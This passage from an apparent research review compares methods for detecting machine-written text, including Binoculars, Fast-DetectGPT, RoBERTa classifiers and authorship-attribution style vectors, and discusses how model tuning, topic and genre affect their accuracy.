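Fast-DetectGPT also outperformed DetectGPT on tuned models. Its AUROC, averaged over news, stories and biomedical answers, was 0.96 for ChatGPT and 0.91 for GPT-4, compared with 0.82 and 0.62 for DetectGPT. At a 1% false positive rate, Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of ChatGPT's stories.

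### Binoculars

A detector usually has the answer but not the prompt. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is predictable given the request, but without the request, the combination of "capybara" and "astrophysics" is very surprising.

Binoculars corrects for this by dividing the passage's log-perplexity by a cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to another. The standard version uses Falcon-7B, a base model, and Falcon-7B-Instruct, its instruction-trained counterpart. Writing $p_b$ for the base model's probabilities and $p_t$ for the instruction-trained model's, the score is

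$$B(x)=\frac{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_i \log p_t(x_i\mid x_{<i})}{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_i\sum_v p_b(v\mid x_{<i})\log p_t(v\mid x_{<i})},$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. An odd subject raises both the top and the bottom of the fraction. A low score indicates machine text, and Hans and colleagues set a general threshold of 0.901.

GPT-4's paragraph about the capybara had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for either human or machine text. The detector still flagged it correctly because its Binoculars score was only 0.73, which implies a denominator of about 3.0. If both models gave the same probabilities for the ten-choice passage, the denominator would be their entropy, 1.030, and the score would be 0.86.

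In the original tests, Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's news articles, stories and student essays at a false positive rate of 0.01%. It also flagged 89.57% of a large set of GPT-4 answers at the general threshold. Hans and colleagues suggest that one detector could work on text from many models because the models had similar designs and were probably trained on web pages from similar dates. Later models may fit that description less well.

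A low score shows that a language model could easily have produced the passage, which is sometimes true of text that people wrote. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and two of the ten other famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried also scored below the threshold for human text. Such texts appear so often in training data that models memorise them.

Researchers can also misread whether high or low scores indicate machine-written text. Baidya and colleagues found that a simple perplexity rule did worse than chance because it gave human text the higher scores. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* reports an AUROC of 0.217 for Binoculars, which may reflect a similar reversal. If so, the correct AUROC would be 0.783.

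### Why tuning can raise or lower a score

Preference tuning usually concentrates a model's probability on fewer phrasings. If the scoring model also assigns those phrasings high probability, the text becomes more predictable and easier to detect. But tuning also makes the writing model's probabilities differ more from those of the scoring model, which is often an older base model. If the scoring model assigns the favoured phrasings low probability, the text scores as less predictable and becomes harder to detect.

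The table applies both scores to the tuned models from the earlier worked example. The scoring model gives the three phrasings probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and people use the phrasings in the same proportions. Entropy and surprise are in natural-log units. The fourth column shows what the Binoculars score would be if both of the models it uses gave those probabilities.

| Writer | Writer's entropy | Average surprise to the scoring model | Binoculars score | Fast-DetectGPT score, 100 choices |
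|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Model tuned towards typical text | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Release that favours "suggests" | 0.40 | 1.22 | 1.19 | −5.3 |
| Release that favours "highlights" | 0.59 | 1.51 | 1.47 | −13.2 |

Binoculars would flag only the model tuned towards typical text. The release that favours "suggests" has the lowest entropy, yet its text is harder for the scoring model to predict than human text is. Both detectors would therefore rate it as less machine-like than a person's writing, even though its score is far from the human average.

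Real passages mix likely and unlikely phrasings, so the net effect has to be measured. Using GPT-Neo as the scorer, Bao and colleagues found that average log-probability detected ChatGPT's text with an AUROC of 0.96 on news and 0.97 on stories. When Mitchell and colleagues had base models score their own text, the average AUROCs were 0.83 and 0.95. ChatGPT's text was thus easier to detect, even though a different model scored it. With GPT-Neo scoring GPT-4's text, the AUROC was only 0.80 on news and 0.86 on stories.

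The scoring model's predictions also tended to have lower entropy, meaning they were more certain, for ChatGPT's text than for human text. A detector that treats high entropy as a sign of machine writing had an average AUROC of 0.50 on the five base models, no better than guessing, but only 0.27 on ChatGPT's text. Its AUROC on GPT-4's text was 0.38, a weaker effect in the same direction.

Tuning may not account for all of this, because sampling settings have a similar effect. When Mitchell and colleagues generated text from the same base models but discarded the least likely tokens at each step, the AUROC of average log-probability on news rose from 0.83 to 0.92.

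### Text from base models

The early results show that likelihood detectors can catch text from base models, at least when the models are small and the detector has access to the model that wrote the text. Text from larger base models was harder to detect. On Wikipedia passages, DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.99 for GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) to 0.79 for GPT-NeoX (20 billion). The AUROC for detection by average log-probability fell from 0.91 to 0.71.

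*Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, often classified base-model text as human, but not text from the instruction-tuned versions. This fits the aim of the original training, which is to match the probabilities of existing text. A base model that matched them perfectly, sampled at a temperature of 1, would be impossible to detect. Tuning has a different aim and can leave signs that the base model's text lacks.

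### One model before and after RLHF

Xu and Zubiaga ran two detectors on text from every training stage of Llama-7B, an early Llama model, for two tasks. For question answering, they trained the model on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The texts for this task included computer code. For instruction following, they used versions of the model from the AlpacaFarm project, which had trained Llama-7B on answers by an OpenAI model and used other language models to imitate human raters.

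For each stage, they gave Fast-DetectGPT and GPTZero 100 machine texts and 100 human texts. The table shows AUROC.

| Task and detector | Base model | After instruction training | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Instruction following, GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Question answering, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Question answering, GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

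Xu and Zubiaga conclude that RLHF makes text longer, more repetitive and easier to detect. The instruction-following results support this, but in question answering both detectors did worse after RLHF than before it. Fast-DetectGPT also did worse on the RLHF model than on the base model. With 100 texts of each kind, the rise from 0.68 to 0.91 is more than five standard errors, but the overall fall from 0.91 to 0.84 is only about two standard errors, so chance might explain the fall.

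Length probably explains part of the rise. The base model's answer to a question about what soil suits a cactus was "Sandy soil is suitable for cactus," while the RLHF version's answer was four sentences long and also covered watering and sunlight. Across the task, instruction training tripled the average length and RLHF increased it further. Both detectors generally did better on longer texts. Fast-DetectGPT was less sensitive to length than GPTZero, so a change in style may well have contributed too.

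The share of distinct word sequences fell from 0.42 in the base model to 0.24 after instruction training and 0.18 after RLHF. This evidence of repetition has the same weakness, because longer texts tend to reuse more sequences even when the style stays the same.

The human texts in the instruction-following test were biomedical answers written by experts, while the instructions covered general subjects. Some of the measured difference between human and machine text may therefore come from topic. This affects how high the AUROC is more than how much it rises, because the human texts came from the same source at every stage.

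The two tasks may have given opposite results because the models learned from different material. The instruction-following versions learned to imitate another company's model and then learned from preferences supplied by language models. The question-answering versions learned from posts that people had written and voted on. As in the worked example, the effect on a likelihood detector could depend on which phrasings the training favoured.

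### Binoculars on newer models

David tested Binoculars on four OpenAI and four Anthropic models released between March 2023 and May 2025. Each model wrote academic text based on titles, and stories based on Reddit prompts. The OpenAI models also wrote news based on summaries of BBC articles. The table shows the share of machine-written texts that Binoculars caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Model | Released | Academic | News | Stories |
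|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 62% | 41% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0% | 1% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0% | 9% | 27% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 0% | 11% | 30% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 49% | – | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 11% | – | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 5% | – | 62% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | May 2025 | 6% | – | 81% |

Most of the drop in detection among the OpenAI models came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. After that, detection of news rose slightly, and Claude 4 Sonnet's stories were easier to catch than its predecessor's. If models were steadily becoming more like human writers, detection would have kept falling. The type of text matters at least as much as the model's age, since Binoculars caught 81% of Claude 4 Sonnet's stories but only 6% of its academic text.

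David reset the threshold for each dataset using a separate portion of the data, so an outdated threshold cannot explain the failure. Noise cannot explain the collapse on GPT-4o either, because its datasets had about 4,000 examples for each type of text, half of them human. GPT-4.1 had only 667 and the Anthropic models and o4-mini had 800, so 1% of their human texts was at most four documents. The small differences among the newest models may therefore be noise.

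Even for the older GPT-3.5, the 41% on news is far below the original claim of over 90% at a much stricter false positive rate. Hans and colleagues used news from a different collection, so the choice of texts may explain part of the gap.

### Whether the two results conflict

Xu and Zubiaga report AUROC, and their results are close to David's on that measure. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.91 on Xu and Zubiaga's instruction-following model after RLHF. In David's results, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.88–0.98 on GPT-4o, depending on the type of text, and its lowest on any OpenAI model was 0.80. Xu and Zubiaga do not report how many texts Fast-DetectGPT caught at a 1% false positive rate, so their model's text could have become easier to detect on average and still have gone undetected at a strict threshold.

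David's zeros are low even for those AUROC values. Binoculars had an AUROC of 93% on GPT-4.1's academic text. If human and machine scores followed bell curves of equal width, that would mean catching about 40% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. If the machine scores were only a quarter as spread out as the human ones, a detector with the same AUROC would catch fewer than 0.1%, because nearly all machine texts would be fairly predictable but the most predictable 1% of human texts would be even more so.

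Tuning could plausibly produce such a narrow range of scores by making a model's answers more uniform. The human texts with the most machine-like scores might be formulaic abstracts, or articles that the Falcon models had partly memorised. David does not publish the score distributions, so this explanation is untested.

Xu and Zubiaga followed one small, early model through tuning, so they could test for an effect of tuning. David compared more recent models, but they were commercial releases, and comparing them cannot show whether tuning caused any differences.

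The two results can both be true if tuning makes a model's text more predictable than its base model's, while successive releases become less similar to the fixed pair of models that Binoculars uses. Running Binoculars at a 1% false positive rate on text from every training stage of a recent open model, such as Olmo 3, would test this directly.

### How the methods fare on other recent tests

*DetectAnyLLM* (Fu, Guo and Li, 2025) tested the older methods on text from 17 newer models, 13 of them proprietary. The models wrote new passages, or polished or rewrote human ones. All the likelihood detectors used GPT-Neo, released in 2021, as the scoring model.

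| Detector | AUROC, new text | AUROC, polished text | AUROC, rewritten text | New text caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 1.5% |
| DetectGPT | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 2.8% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 43% |

When the threshold was set to flag 5% of human texts, the detector based on average log-probability flagged only 1.5% of machine texts. Polished and rewritten passages are even harder to detect because they keep much of the human author's wording. The test was also designed to be hard, with passages of about 90 to 220 words and instructions to write in a randomly chosen style.

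Fu and colleagues retrained GPT-Neo for detection and reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the new text, so the machine texts could still be distinguished from human writing. The older methods were measuring the wrong property or using the wrong model to measure it.

Results vary just as widely between test collections. *DetectZoo* (2026), which describes a toolkit for running many detectors, reports AUROCs from 0.43 to 0.85 for average log-probability on GPT-4o's text. A detector's published score on one collection therefore does not reliably predict its score on another, even for the same model.

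Researchers still compare new detectors with the two later methods, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) names them as the strongest competitors to its own method on RAID, a large public test collection. But RAID dates from 2024, so good results on it are weak evidence that a detector works on models released since.

### Trained classifiers across model generations

David also trained RoBERTa classifiers on each model's text. For every model and type of text, the classifier caught at least 95% of new text from the model it was trained on, at a 1% false positive rate. The next table shows how well classifiers trained on one OpenAI model's text detected another's, averaged over ten training runs.

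| Classifier trained on | GPT-3.5 text | GPT-4o text | GPT-4.1 text | o4-mini text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 92% | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 98% | 81% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 80% | 96% | 75% |
| o4-mini | 56% | 76% | 96% | 98% |

Among the OpenAI models, classifiers trained on newer models mostly worked better on older ones than the reverse. The classifier trained on GPT-3.5 caught 22% of o4-mini's text, while the one trained on o4-mini caught 56% of GPT-3.5's. Transfer was usually easier between neighbouring models. The GPT-3.5 classifier still caught 92% of GPT-4o's text, although Binoculars had largely failed on that model's academic text and news. Some signs that a classifier can learn evidently remained after a change that made the likelihood detector ineffective.

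With Claude 3 Opus, the oldest of the Anthropic models, the difference was reversed. A classifier trained on Claude 3 Opus caught 58% of Claude 4 Sonnet's text, while one trained on Claude 4 Sonnet caught 48% of Claude 3 Opus's. Transfer from Claude 3 Opus to the other two models was also better than transfer in the opposite direction. Among the three later models, transfer ranged from 79% to 92%.

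Training on several models at once did not fully solve the problem at stricter thresholds. David trained a larger classifier on all four OpenAI models and used a large pool of human text to set the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%. The classifier detected an average of 73% of GPT-4o's text and 34% of GPT-3.5's. Results for GPT-3.5 ranged from 11% to 68% across three training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Adding the Anthropic models to the training data lowered the average for GPT-4o to 38%.

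## What authorship attribution found when topic and genre change

David's classifiers reliably recognised the model they were trained on but often missed other versions. Researchers in authorship attribution, who identify human authors, have a similar problem. A program that recognises a columnist's political articles may fail on the same columnist's book reviews. These researchers have developed tests to show whether a program has learned a writer's style or only the writer's usual subjects.

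In standard authorship attribution, a program compares a disputed text with writing samples from several candidates and picks the most likely author. In authorship verification, the program decides whether two texts have the same author, which is useful when the real author may not be among the candidates.

### Function words, character sequences and style vectors

The oldest computational method of attributing authorship counts function words, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions. Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021), in *The Topic Confusion Task*, trace it to 1963, when Mosteller and Wallace used these counts to work out who wrote the Federalist papers, a set of political essays from the 1780s. Programs that sort texts by subject usually discard function words because they carry little meaning, but these words are useful for attribution because a writer needs "the" and "of" whatever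 the subject.

Another method counts character n-grams, overlapping sequences of *n* characters. The three-character sequences in "the cat" are "the", "he ", "e c", " ca" and "cat". Character n-grams capture word endings, punctuation and spelling habits. Stamatatos (2013) points out in *On the Robustness of Authorship Attribution Based on Character N-gram Features* that they also tolerate errors. "Stilometric" shares six of its nine three-character sequences with "stylometric", while a program that counts whole words would treat the two as unrelated. But the sequences in "election" also reveal an article's topic.

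More recent programs use a neural network to turn text into a list of numbers, called a style vector. LUAR, which Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, introduced, produces 512 numbers for a collection of passages. To compare two collections, the program computes the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. During training, the network receives two collections from each of 128 authors at a time. For a collection $i$ whose partner by the same author is $j$, training increases

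$$\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)},$$

where $z_i$ is the vector for collection $i$, scaled to length one, and $\tau$ is 0.01. The fraction is large when the partner is more similar to $i$ than the other authors' collections are. Because $\tau$ is so small, a lead of only 0.02 in similarity makes the partner's term 7.4 times as large as a rival's. The formula has no term for style as such. If each author keeps to one subject, the network can do well by grouping texts by subject.

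### When each author has a different subject

Suppose author A's training articles are all about politics and author B's are all about sport. A classifier has two independent clues. Topic words such as "election" and "goal" indicate the right author in 95% of articles, and A's habit of writing "however" where B writes "but" does so in 80%. The classifier weights each clue by its log-odds, which is $\ln(0.95/0.05)=2.94$ for the topic words and $\ln(0.80/0.20)=1.39$ for the habit. When the clues conflict, the classifier always follows the topic words because they have the larger weight, so it correctly attributes 95% of new articles on the same subjects.

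If the authors then swap subjects, the topic clue is right only 5% of the time. The classifier still gives it more weight than the habit, so its accuracy also falls to 5%. A classifier that used only the habit would have been right 80% of the time before and after the swap.

A test on a third subject might not reveal this fault. If A and B both wrote about gardening and used neither "election" nor "goal", the first classifier would rely on the habit instead and get 80% right.

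### Newspaper articles on new topics

In his 2013 experiments, Stamatatos trained classifiers on up to ten politics articles by each of 13 writers for the *Guardian*, a British newspaper, and tested them on other articles by the same writers. Classifiers that used character sequences attributed every politics article to the right writer. They were less accurate on articles about society, world affairs and the UK, but still did better than classifiers that used whole words.

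The best number of features depended on the topic of the test articles. For politics articles, adding rarer character sequences kept improving accuracy. But for society articles, accuracy peaked at about the 3,500 most frequent sequences and then dropped considerably, because rare sequences mostly reflect the subject. Settings tuned on familiar topics would therefore have suited new ones poorly.

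The best result on book reviews was lower than the best result on any of the three new topics. Including rare sequences helped on the reviews, where results peaked at about 9,000 sequences. Stamatatos suggests this may be because some of the reviews were of political books.

*Authorship Attribution Using Text Distortion* (Stamatatos, 2017) tests a way to hide a text's topic by keeping the most common English words and replacing each letter of the others with an asterisk. With the 100 most common words visible, "The cars, slightly smaller than the Ford Taurus" becomes `The ****, ******** ******* than the **** ******`. Function words, punctuation and word lengths remain.

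Masking raised the average accuracy of attribution based on character sequences from 66.2% to 75.1% on *Guardian* articles about topics absent from training. It raised accuracy from 39.4% to 58.9% when the training texts were book reviews and the test texts were opinion articles.

Masking did not improve accuracy on news stories by ten Reuters reporters, each of whom covered particular subjects. "Prague" appeared in 74 of these stories, all by the same reporter. Accuracy was 80.6% without masking and 78.2% with it, a difference that chance could explain. Subject is a useful clue as long as reporters keep to their usual beats, but such a test cannot show what would happen if they switched beats.

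### Swapping topics between groups of authors

With only two authors, an error after a topic swap could come from the change of topic or from the classifier's failure to distinguish the two writers' styles. To separate these causes, Altakrori and colleagues divided twelve *Guardian* authors at a time into two groups of six. In training, all of one group's articles were on one topic and all of the other's were on another. For the test, the groups swapped topics. A classifier that relies on topic will tend to choose an author from the wrong group.

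Six of the eleven wrong authors are in the other group, so about 55% of errors would fall in that group if they were unrelated to topic. The table's fifth column shows the actual share, and the last column shows accuracy in an ordinary test on new topics.

| Features | Correct after swap | Wrong, same group | Wrong, other group | Share of errors in other group | Correct on new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
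| 371 style measures | 63.1% | 15.7% | 21.2% | 57% | 61.2% |
| Part-of-speech sequences | 72.0% | 11.5% | 16.6% | 59% | 71.0% |
| Character sequences | 70.1% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 77% | 77.3% |
| Word sequences | 62.5% | 7.9% | 29.6% | 79% | 77.7% |
| Masked word sequences, style measures and parts of speech | 83.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 60% | 82.8% |
| RoBERTa, one copy per author | 57.8% | 7.1% | 35.1% | 83% | 70.8% |

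Word sequences did well on new topics but lost 15 points after the swap, much like the classifier in the two-author example. Topic seldom caused errors in the style measures, since their errors were distributed almost as they would be by chance, but these measures held too little information about each author.

For the last row, Altakrori and colleagues trained a copy of RoBERTa on each author's articles and chose the author whose copy gave the disputed text the lowest perplexity. On new topics this method was about as accurate as part-of-speech sequences, but after the swap it picked authors from the wrong group more than twice as often. Many detectors of machine text, including David's, are also based on RoBERTa. Those detectors are trained on hundreds or thousands of examples, while each copy was trained on only about ten articles, so the result is a reason to test the detectors for topic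 effects but doesn't prove they have them.

### Same author or same conversation

Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, changed the training examples to make topic less useful for identifying authors. They trained RoBERTa on 210,000 sets of three Reddit posts, two by one author and a third by another. In one version, the third post could come from anywhere on Reddit. In another, it came from the same conversation as the first post, so both were usually about the same topic.

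The version without this control did better when the different-author posts in the test came from anywhere, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.71 for the controlled version. When those posts came from the same conversation, its AUROC fell to 0.58, while the controlled version's was 0.69. RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.53 on this second test before any training on authorship. Much of what the uncontrolled version had learned was therefore of no use once the topics matched.

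Even the controlled version did not fully separate style from content. In a further test, the researchers gave each network a sentence and two options, one with the same style but different content and the other with the same content but a different style. The best network chose the matching style 42% of the time, compared with 24% for the best one trained without control, and both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing. The test is hard because the option with matching content usually shares many words with the original sentence.

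Wegmann and colleagues also grouped posts by their vectors to see what the best network had learned. Some groups had obvious features, such as a missing final full stop, a lower-case "i" or a curly apostrophe. These habits are consistent, but an apostrophe's shape often depends on the writer's phone or word processor, so a classifier that appears to distinguish two authors could be distinguishing their devices.

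### From essays to emails and speech

PAN, a long-running series of competitions in text analysis, has tested verification across larger changes. In 2020 and 2021, the texts were fan fiction, amateur stories set in existing fictional worlds. The results were rather high, according to *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2022* (Stamatatos, Kestemont and colleagues, 2022). Most of these writers may keep their habits when they move from one fictional world to another, although the organisers could not rule out other causes.

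The 2022 task paired different kinds of writing by people aged 18 to 22: essays, emails, text messages and business memos. The training and test sets each had 56 authors, with no author in both, and the organisers replaced names and places with general labels. The best of the seven entries had an AUROC of only 0.598.

Short texts cannot fully explain the low scores. The test essays averaged about 10,000 characters and the emails 2,300, yet the best AUROC for pairing essays with emails was 0.588. The best AUROC for pairing emails with text messages was higher, at 0.613, even though the text-message samples averaged only 600 characters.

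A simple program that compared four-character sequences ranked first overall, ahead of entries that used large pretrained models. This is weak evidence for simple features, because the program labeled 9,199 pairs "same author" and only 17 "different authors", and left the rest unanswered. It scored 0.669 on F1, one of the five measures in the ranking. Half the pairs had the same author, so answering "same author" every time would have scored 0.667.

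In 2023, the organisers of the PAN authorship verification task added interviews and transcribed speech. Stamatatos, Kredens and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2023*, describe the performance of all eleven teams' programs as "quite low". People's language habits therefore seem fairly stable when only the topic changes, but much harder to recognise when the genre changes.

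### Which training texts transfer

"Learning Universal Authorship Representations" tests whether a model that learns to represent writing style as a vector from one source works on another. The model, LUAR, was trained on Reddit comments, Amazon product reviews or fan fiction, and then given a sample by an author it had not seen in training. The table shows how often another sample by the same author was among the eight most similar in a large collection.

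| Training texts | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Amazon | Tested on fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 1 million authors | 65.6% | 68.9% | 41.6% |
| Amazon, 100,000 authors | 23.7% | 82.5% | 36.4% |
| Fan fiction, about 25,000 authors | 12.1% | 28.9% | 50.9% |

Training on Reddit transferred best, which Rivera Soto and colleagues attribute to its many authors and varied subjects. The number of authors clearly matters, because with only 100,000 Reddit authors the result on fan fiction fell to 36.7%, almost the same as after training on Amazon. But raising the number of Amazon authors to 500,000 improved the result by only about 2%. More authors may help mainly when they bring new subjects, although the small gain could also be because the added Amazon authors had written fewer reviews each.

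Adding a second source of training data sometimes made results worse. A network trained on both Reddit and fan fiction found 53.5% of the matches on Amazon, while one trained on Reddit alone found 68.9%. *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* concludes that such networks are generally not universal.

*Layered Insights* (2025) improved transfer by using information from every layer of the network instead of only the last. Trained on the same mixture of Reddit and fan fiction, its method found 69.4% of the matches on Amazon, which recovers about what LUAR lost when fan fiction was added to the training data.

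*Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (2025) compared several neural networks, including LUAR, with a set of readable grammar features, and every network did better than the grammar features alone. Grammar had done better than neural models in the topic-swapping experiment, but those models had learned each author from a handful of articles, while LUAR had learned from many authors what tends to distinguish one writer from another.

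The amount of text available at test time also makes a large difference. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) used LUAR to judge how well language models imitate particular bloggers, and first checked it on real blogs. LUAR, trained only on Reddit, had an AUROC of 0.76 when comparing single posts and 0.96 when comparing groups of five. A teacher or editor with one short text is closer to the single-post case.

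### Detecting a model from a few examples

A style vector should identify a model that writes consistently enough, just as it can identify a human author. *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations* (Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a version of LUAR trained on comments that five million Reddit users wrote from 2015 to 2019, before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed.

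The user collects a few passages known to come from a particular model. The network turns them into one vector and the questioned passages into another, and the program flags the questioned passages if the two vectors' cosine similarity is above a threshold. This doesn't require retraining the network or access to the model's token probabilities.

The test included Amazon reviews for which ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each had to imitate real reviewers. It also included text on other subjects from a public collection. In the main comparison, each sample contained ten passages of up to 128 tokens.

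Rivera Soto and colleagues measured AUROC only over false positive rates up to 1%, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0.5. The last column below converts their scores into the average true positive rate over that range.

| Method | Training texts | Has examples from the target model | Average true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style vectors | Reddit users | Yes | 92% |
| Prototypical network | GPT-2, OPT and human posts | Yes | 90% |
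| Vectors of meaning | General text | Yes | 43% |
| Token ranks under GPT-2 | None specific to detection | No | 55% |
| Ordinary classifier | GPT-2, OPT and human posts | No | 12% |

Given the same examples, vectors that represent meaning did much worse than style vectors, so the style vectors' success did not come only from recognising the subject. The examples were at least as important as the choice of vectors. An ordinary classifier trained on text from GPT-2 and OPT, two older base models, caught 12% of samples from the newer models. A prototypical network, which also compares new texts with examples, was trained on the same text and caught 90% once it had examples from the target. The style vectors, trained only on human writing, caught slightly more.

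In this test, further training on text by GPT-2 and OPT lowered the style vectors' average true positive rate from 92% to 88%. Training on how authors differ in general was at least as useful as training on how earlier models write.

The method still needs examples from each model it is meant to detect, ideally of the same kind of writing. It reached 92% detection from ten short passages, so it can be adapted to a new model with little text, but this result does not show that a vector taken from one version would work on the next. The three chatbots also date from 2023 or earlier, and companies have since changed much about how they train models.

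The method also became less effective as a second program paraphrased a larger share of the machine text. Adding a paraphrased copy of the known examples recovered part of the loss, but the user would have to anticipate the paraphrasing.

Later papers build on the approach. *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (2026) cites it as evidence that features learned from human authors transfer to machine text. *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026) credits it with more robustness to paraphrasing than the original results showed, but notes that style vectors still mix style with content. Its own method, LUSR, tries to separate the two by learning to reverse paraphrases. A paraphrase keeps the content and changes the wording, so the extra information needed to restore the original should mostly be style.

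### How far a model resembles a human author

Detectors need the same control for topic. A classifier trained on human and machine texts about different subjects, like those in Xu and Zubiaga's instruction-following test, could separate the two groups without learning anything about machine style. Wegmann and colleagues' results suggest how misleading this can be, since the AUROC of their network trained without topic control fell by 0.21 when the topics matched.

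Controlling for topic is easier with models than with people, because a researcher can ask a model for text on any subject, while a columnist may never have written about sport. Researchers can therefore match every human text with a machine text of the same topic and genre. They can also adapt the swapping test by training a detector on machine text about politics and human text about sport, then testing it with the subjects exchanged. To measure the effects of topic and model version separately, they can swap the subjects while keeping the version fixed, then change the version while keeping the subjects fixed.

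Testing detectors on unseen kinds of writing also matters. In the PAN tasks, even people became hard to recognise when they moved from essays to emails. A prompt can also switch a model between genres, so a detector that works on a model's essays may fail on its emails even if the model has not changed. Prompts that ask only for a different voice may matter less, since the three chatbots in the 2024 study remained recognisable when they tried to imitate the styles of thousands of individual reviewers.

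The comparison with human authors fails over time because a model's habits can change faster than a person's. LUAR's Reddit and Amazon tests used posts written later than the training data, and authors were still recognisable because people keep many of their habits for years. A company can change a model's habits in one round of training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. For a detector, a new release can therefore resemble a new author more than a familiar author writing on a new topic. Controlling for topic does not help a program recognise an author whose work it has never seen. However, transfer was easier between neighbouring releases in David's tests, which suggests that related versions sometimes share habits.

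Masking rare words helped with attributing text to human authors, but it could make machine-written text harder to detect. Rare words in human writing usually indicate the subject, whereas GPT-4o's "tapestry" is a sign of the model. Masking would hide that word and the "-ing" endings of the participial clauses that tuned models overuse. Part-of-speech sequences would preserve those clauses while leaving out most of the subject matter, but they might not work on the next release, since Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Llama differed from human grammar in different ways.

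## Classifiers trained on base models and tested on tuned ones

A classifier whose machine-written training examples came from a base model may depend on flaws that tuning removes, and it has not learned to detect habits that tuning adds. It can still work on a tuned model's text if enough of the signs it learned remain.

### How researchers build a classifier

Researchers start with pairs of human and machine texts on the same subject, so that the classifier cannot tell them apart by topic. Baidya and colleagues used 23,363 questions, each with one answer by a person and one by ChatGPT. Because chatbots tend to write longer answers than people, the researchers also matched each human answer with a machine answer whose word count was within 20% of the human answer's.

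Formatting can also reveal that a text is machine-written. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, deleted openings such as "Certainly!", section titles, bullet points and stray asterisks from their machine texts. This makes a classifier rely on the language itself, but also removes clues that a detector could use in practice.

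The classifier is usually an encoder, a language model that reads a whole passage at once and turns it into a list of numbers, $h$. RoBERTa, a common choice, reads up to 512 tokens. Researchers add a small final layer that converts the list into a probability that a machine wrote the passage:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Training, called fine-tuning, adjusts the weights $w$, the constant $b$ and the encoder to reduce the average of $-\log p$ over machine texts and $-\log(1-p)$ over human texts. It takes little computation. Baidya and colleagues went through their examples once, and Xia and colleagues three times.

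The last step is to choose a threshold, and many studies use $p=0.5$. This can flag too many human texts even when the classifier ranks texts almost perfectly. Baidya and colleagues' RoBERTa classifier had an AUROC of 0.9994 on new ChatGPT answers, but its accuracy at the default threshold was 96.8%. It gave machine answers an average probability of 1.0000 of being machine-written, so nearly all its errors must have been on human answers. With equal numbers of human and machine answers, it wrongly flagged about 6% of the human ones.

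### Signs that tuning removes and adds

Text from a base model often contains sampling errors, in which the model draws a token that doesn't fit and then continues as if it did, so the passage may change subject or contradict itself. At low temperatures the model tends to repeat itself instead, because each repeated phrase makes further repetition more probable. A classifier can learn to treat both problems as signs of machine-written text.

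Suppose a base model makes a noticeable error at 1% of tokens, and people make one at 0.01%. In a passage of 300 tokens, the chance of at least one error is $1-0.99^{300}$, or 95%, for the model and 3% for a person, so a detector that looks only for such errors would work well. If tuning cuts the model's error rate to 0.1%, the detector catches only 26% of its passages. These invented rates show how a classifier can fail because a model has become more fluent, whether or not its style has become more human.

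*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that tuning improves fluency. Base models and their tuned versions received the same openings of human texts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the results. With ties counted as half a win, Claude rated the tuned version more fluent in 94% of comparisons and more relevant in 97%. The relevance result is less informative because the tuned models' prompts also described the subject, while the base models mostly had to infer it from the opening.

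Tuned models also reused less existing wording. Anand and colleagues measured the longest run of words at each position in a text that also appeared in a large collection of pre-2023 writing. In scientific abstracts, these runs averaged 8.8 words for base models, 6.3 for tuned models and 12.2 for people. The human average is probably inflated because the collection includes the source of the abstracts.

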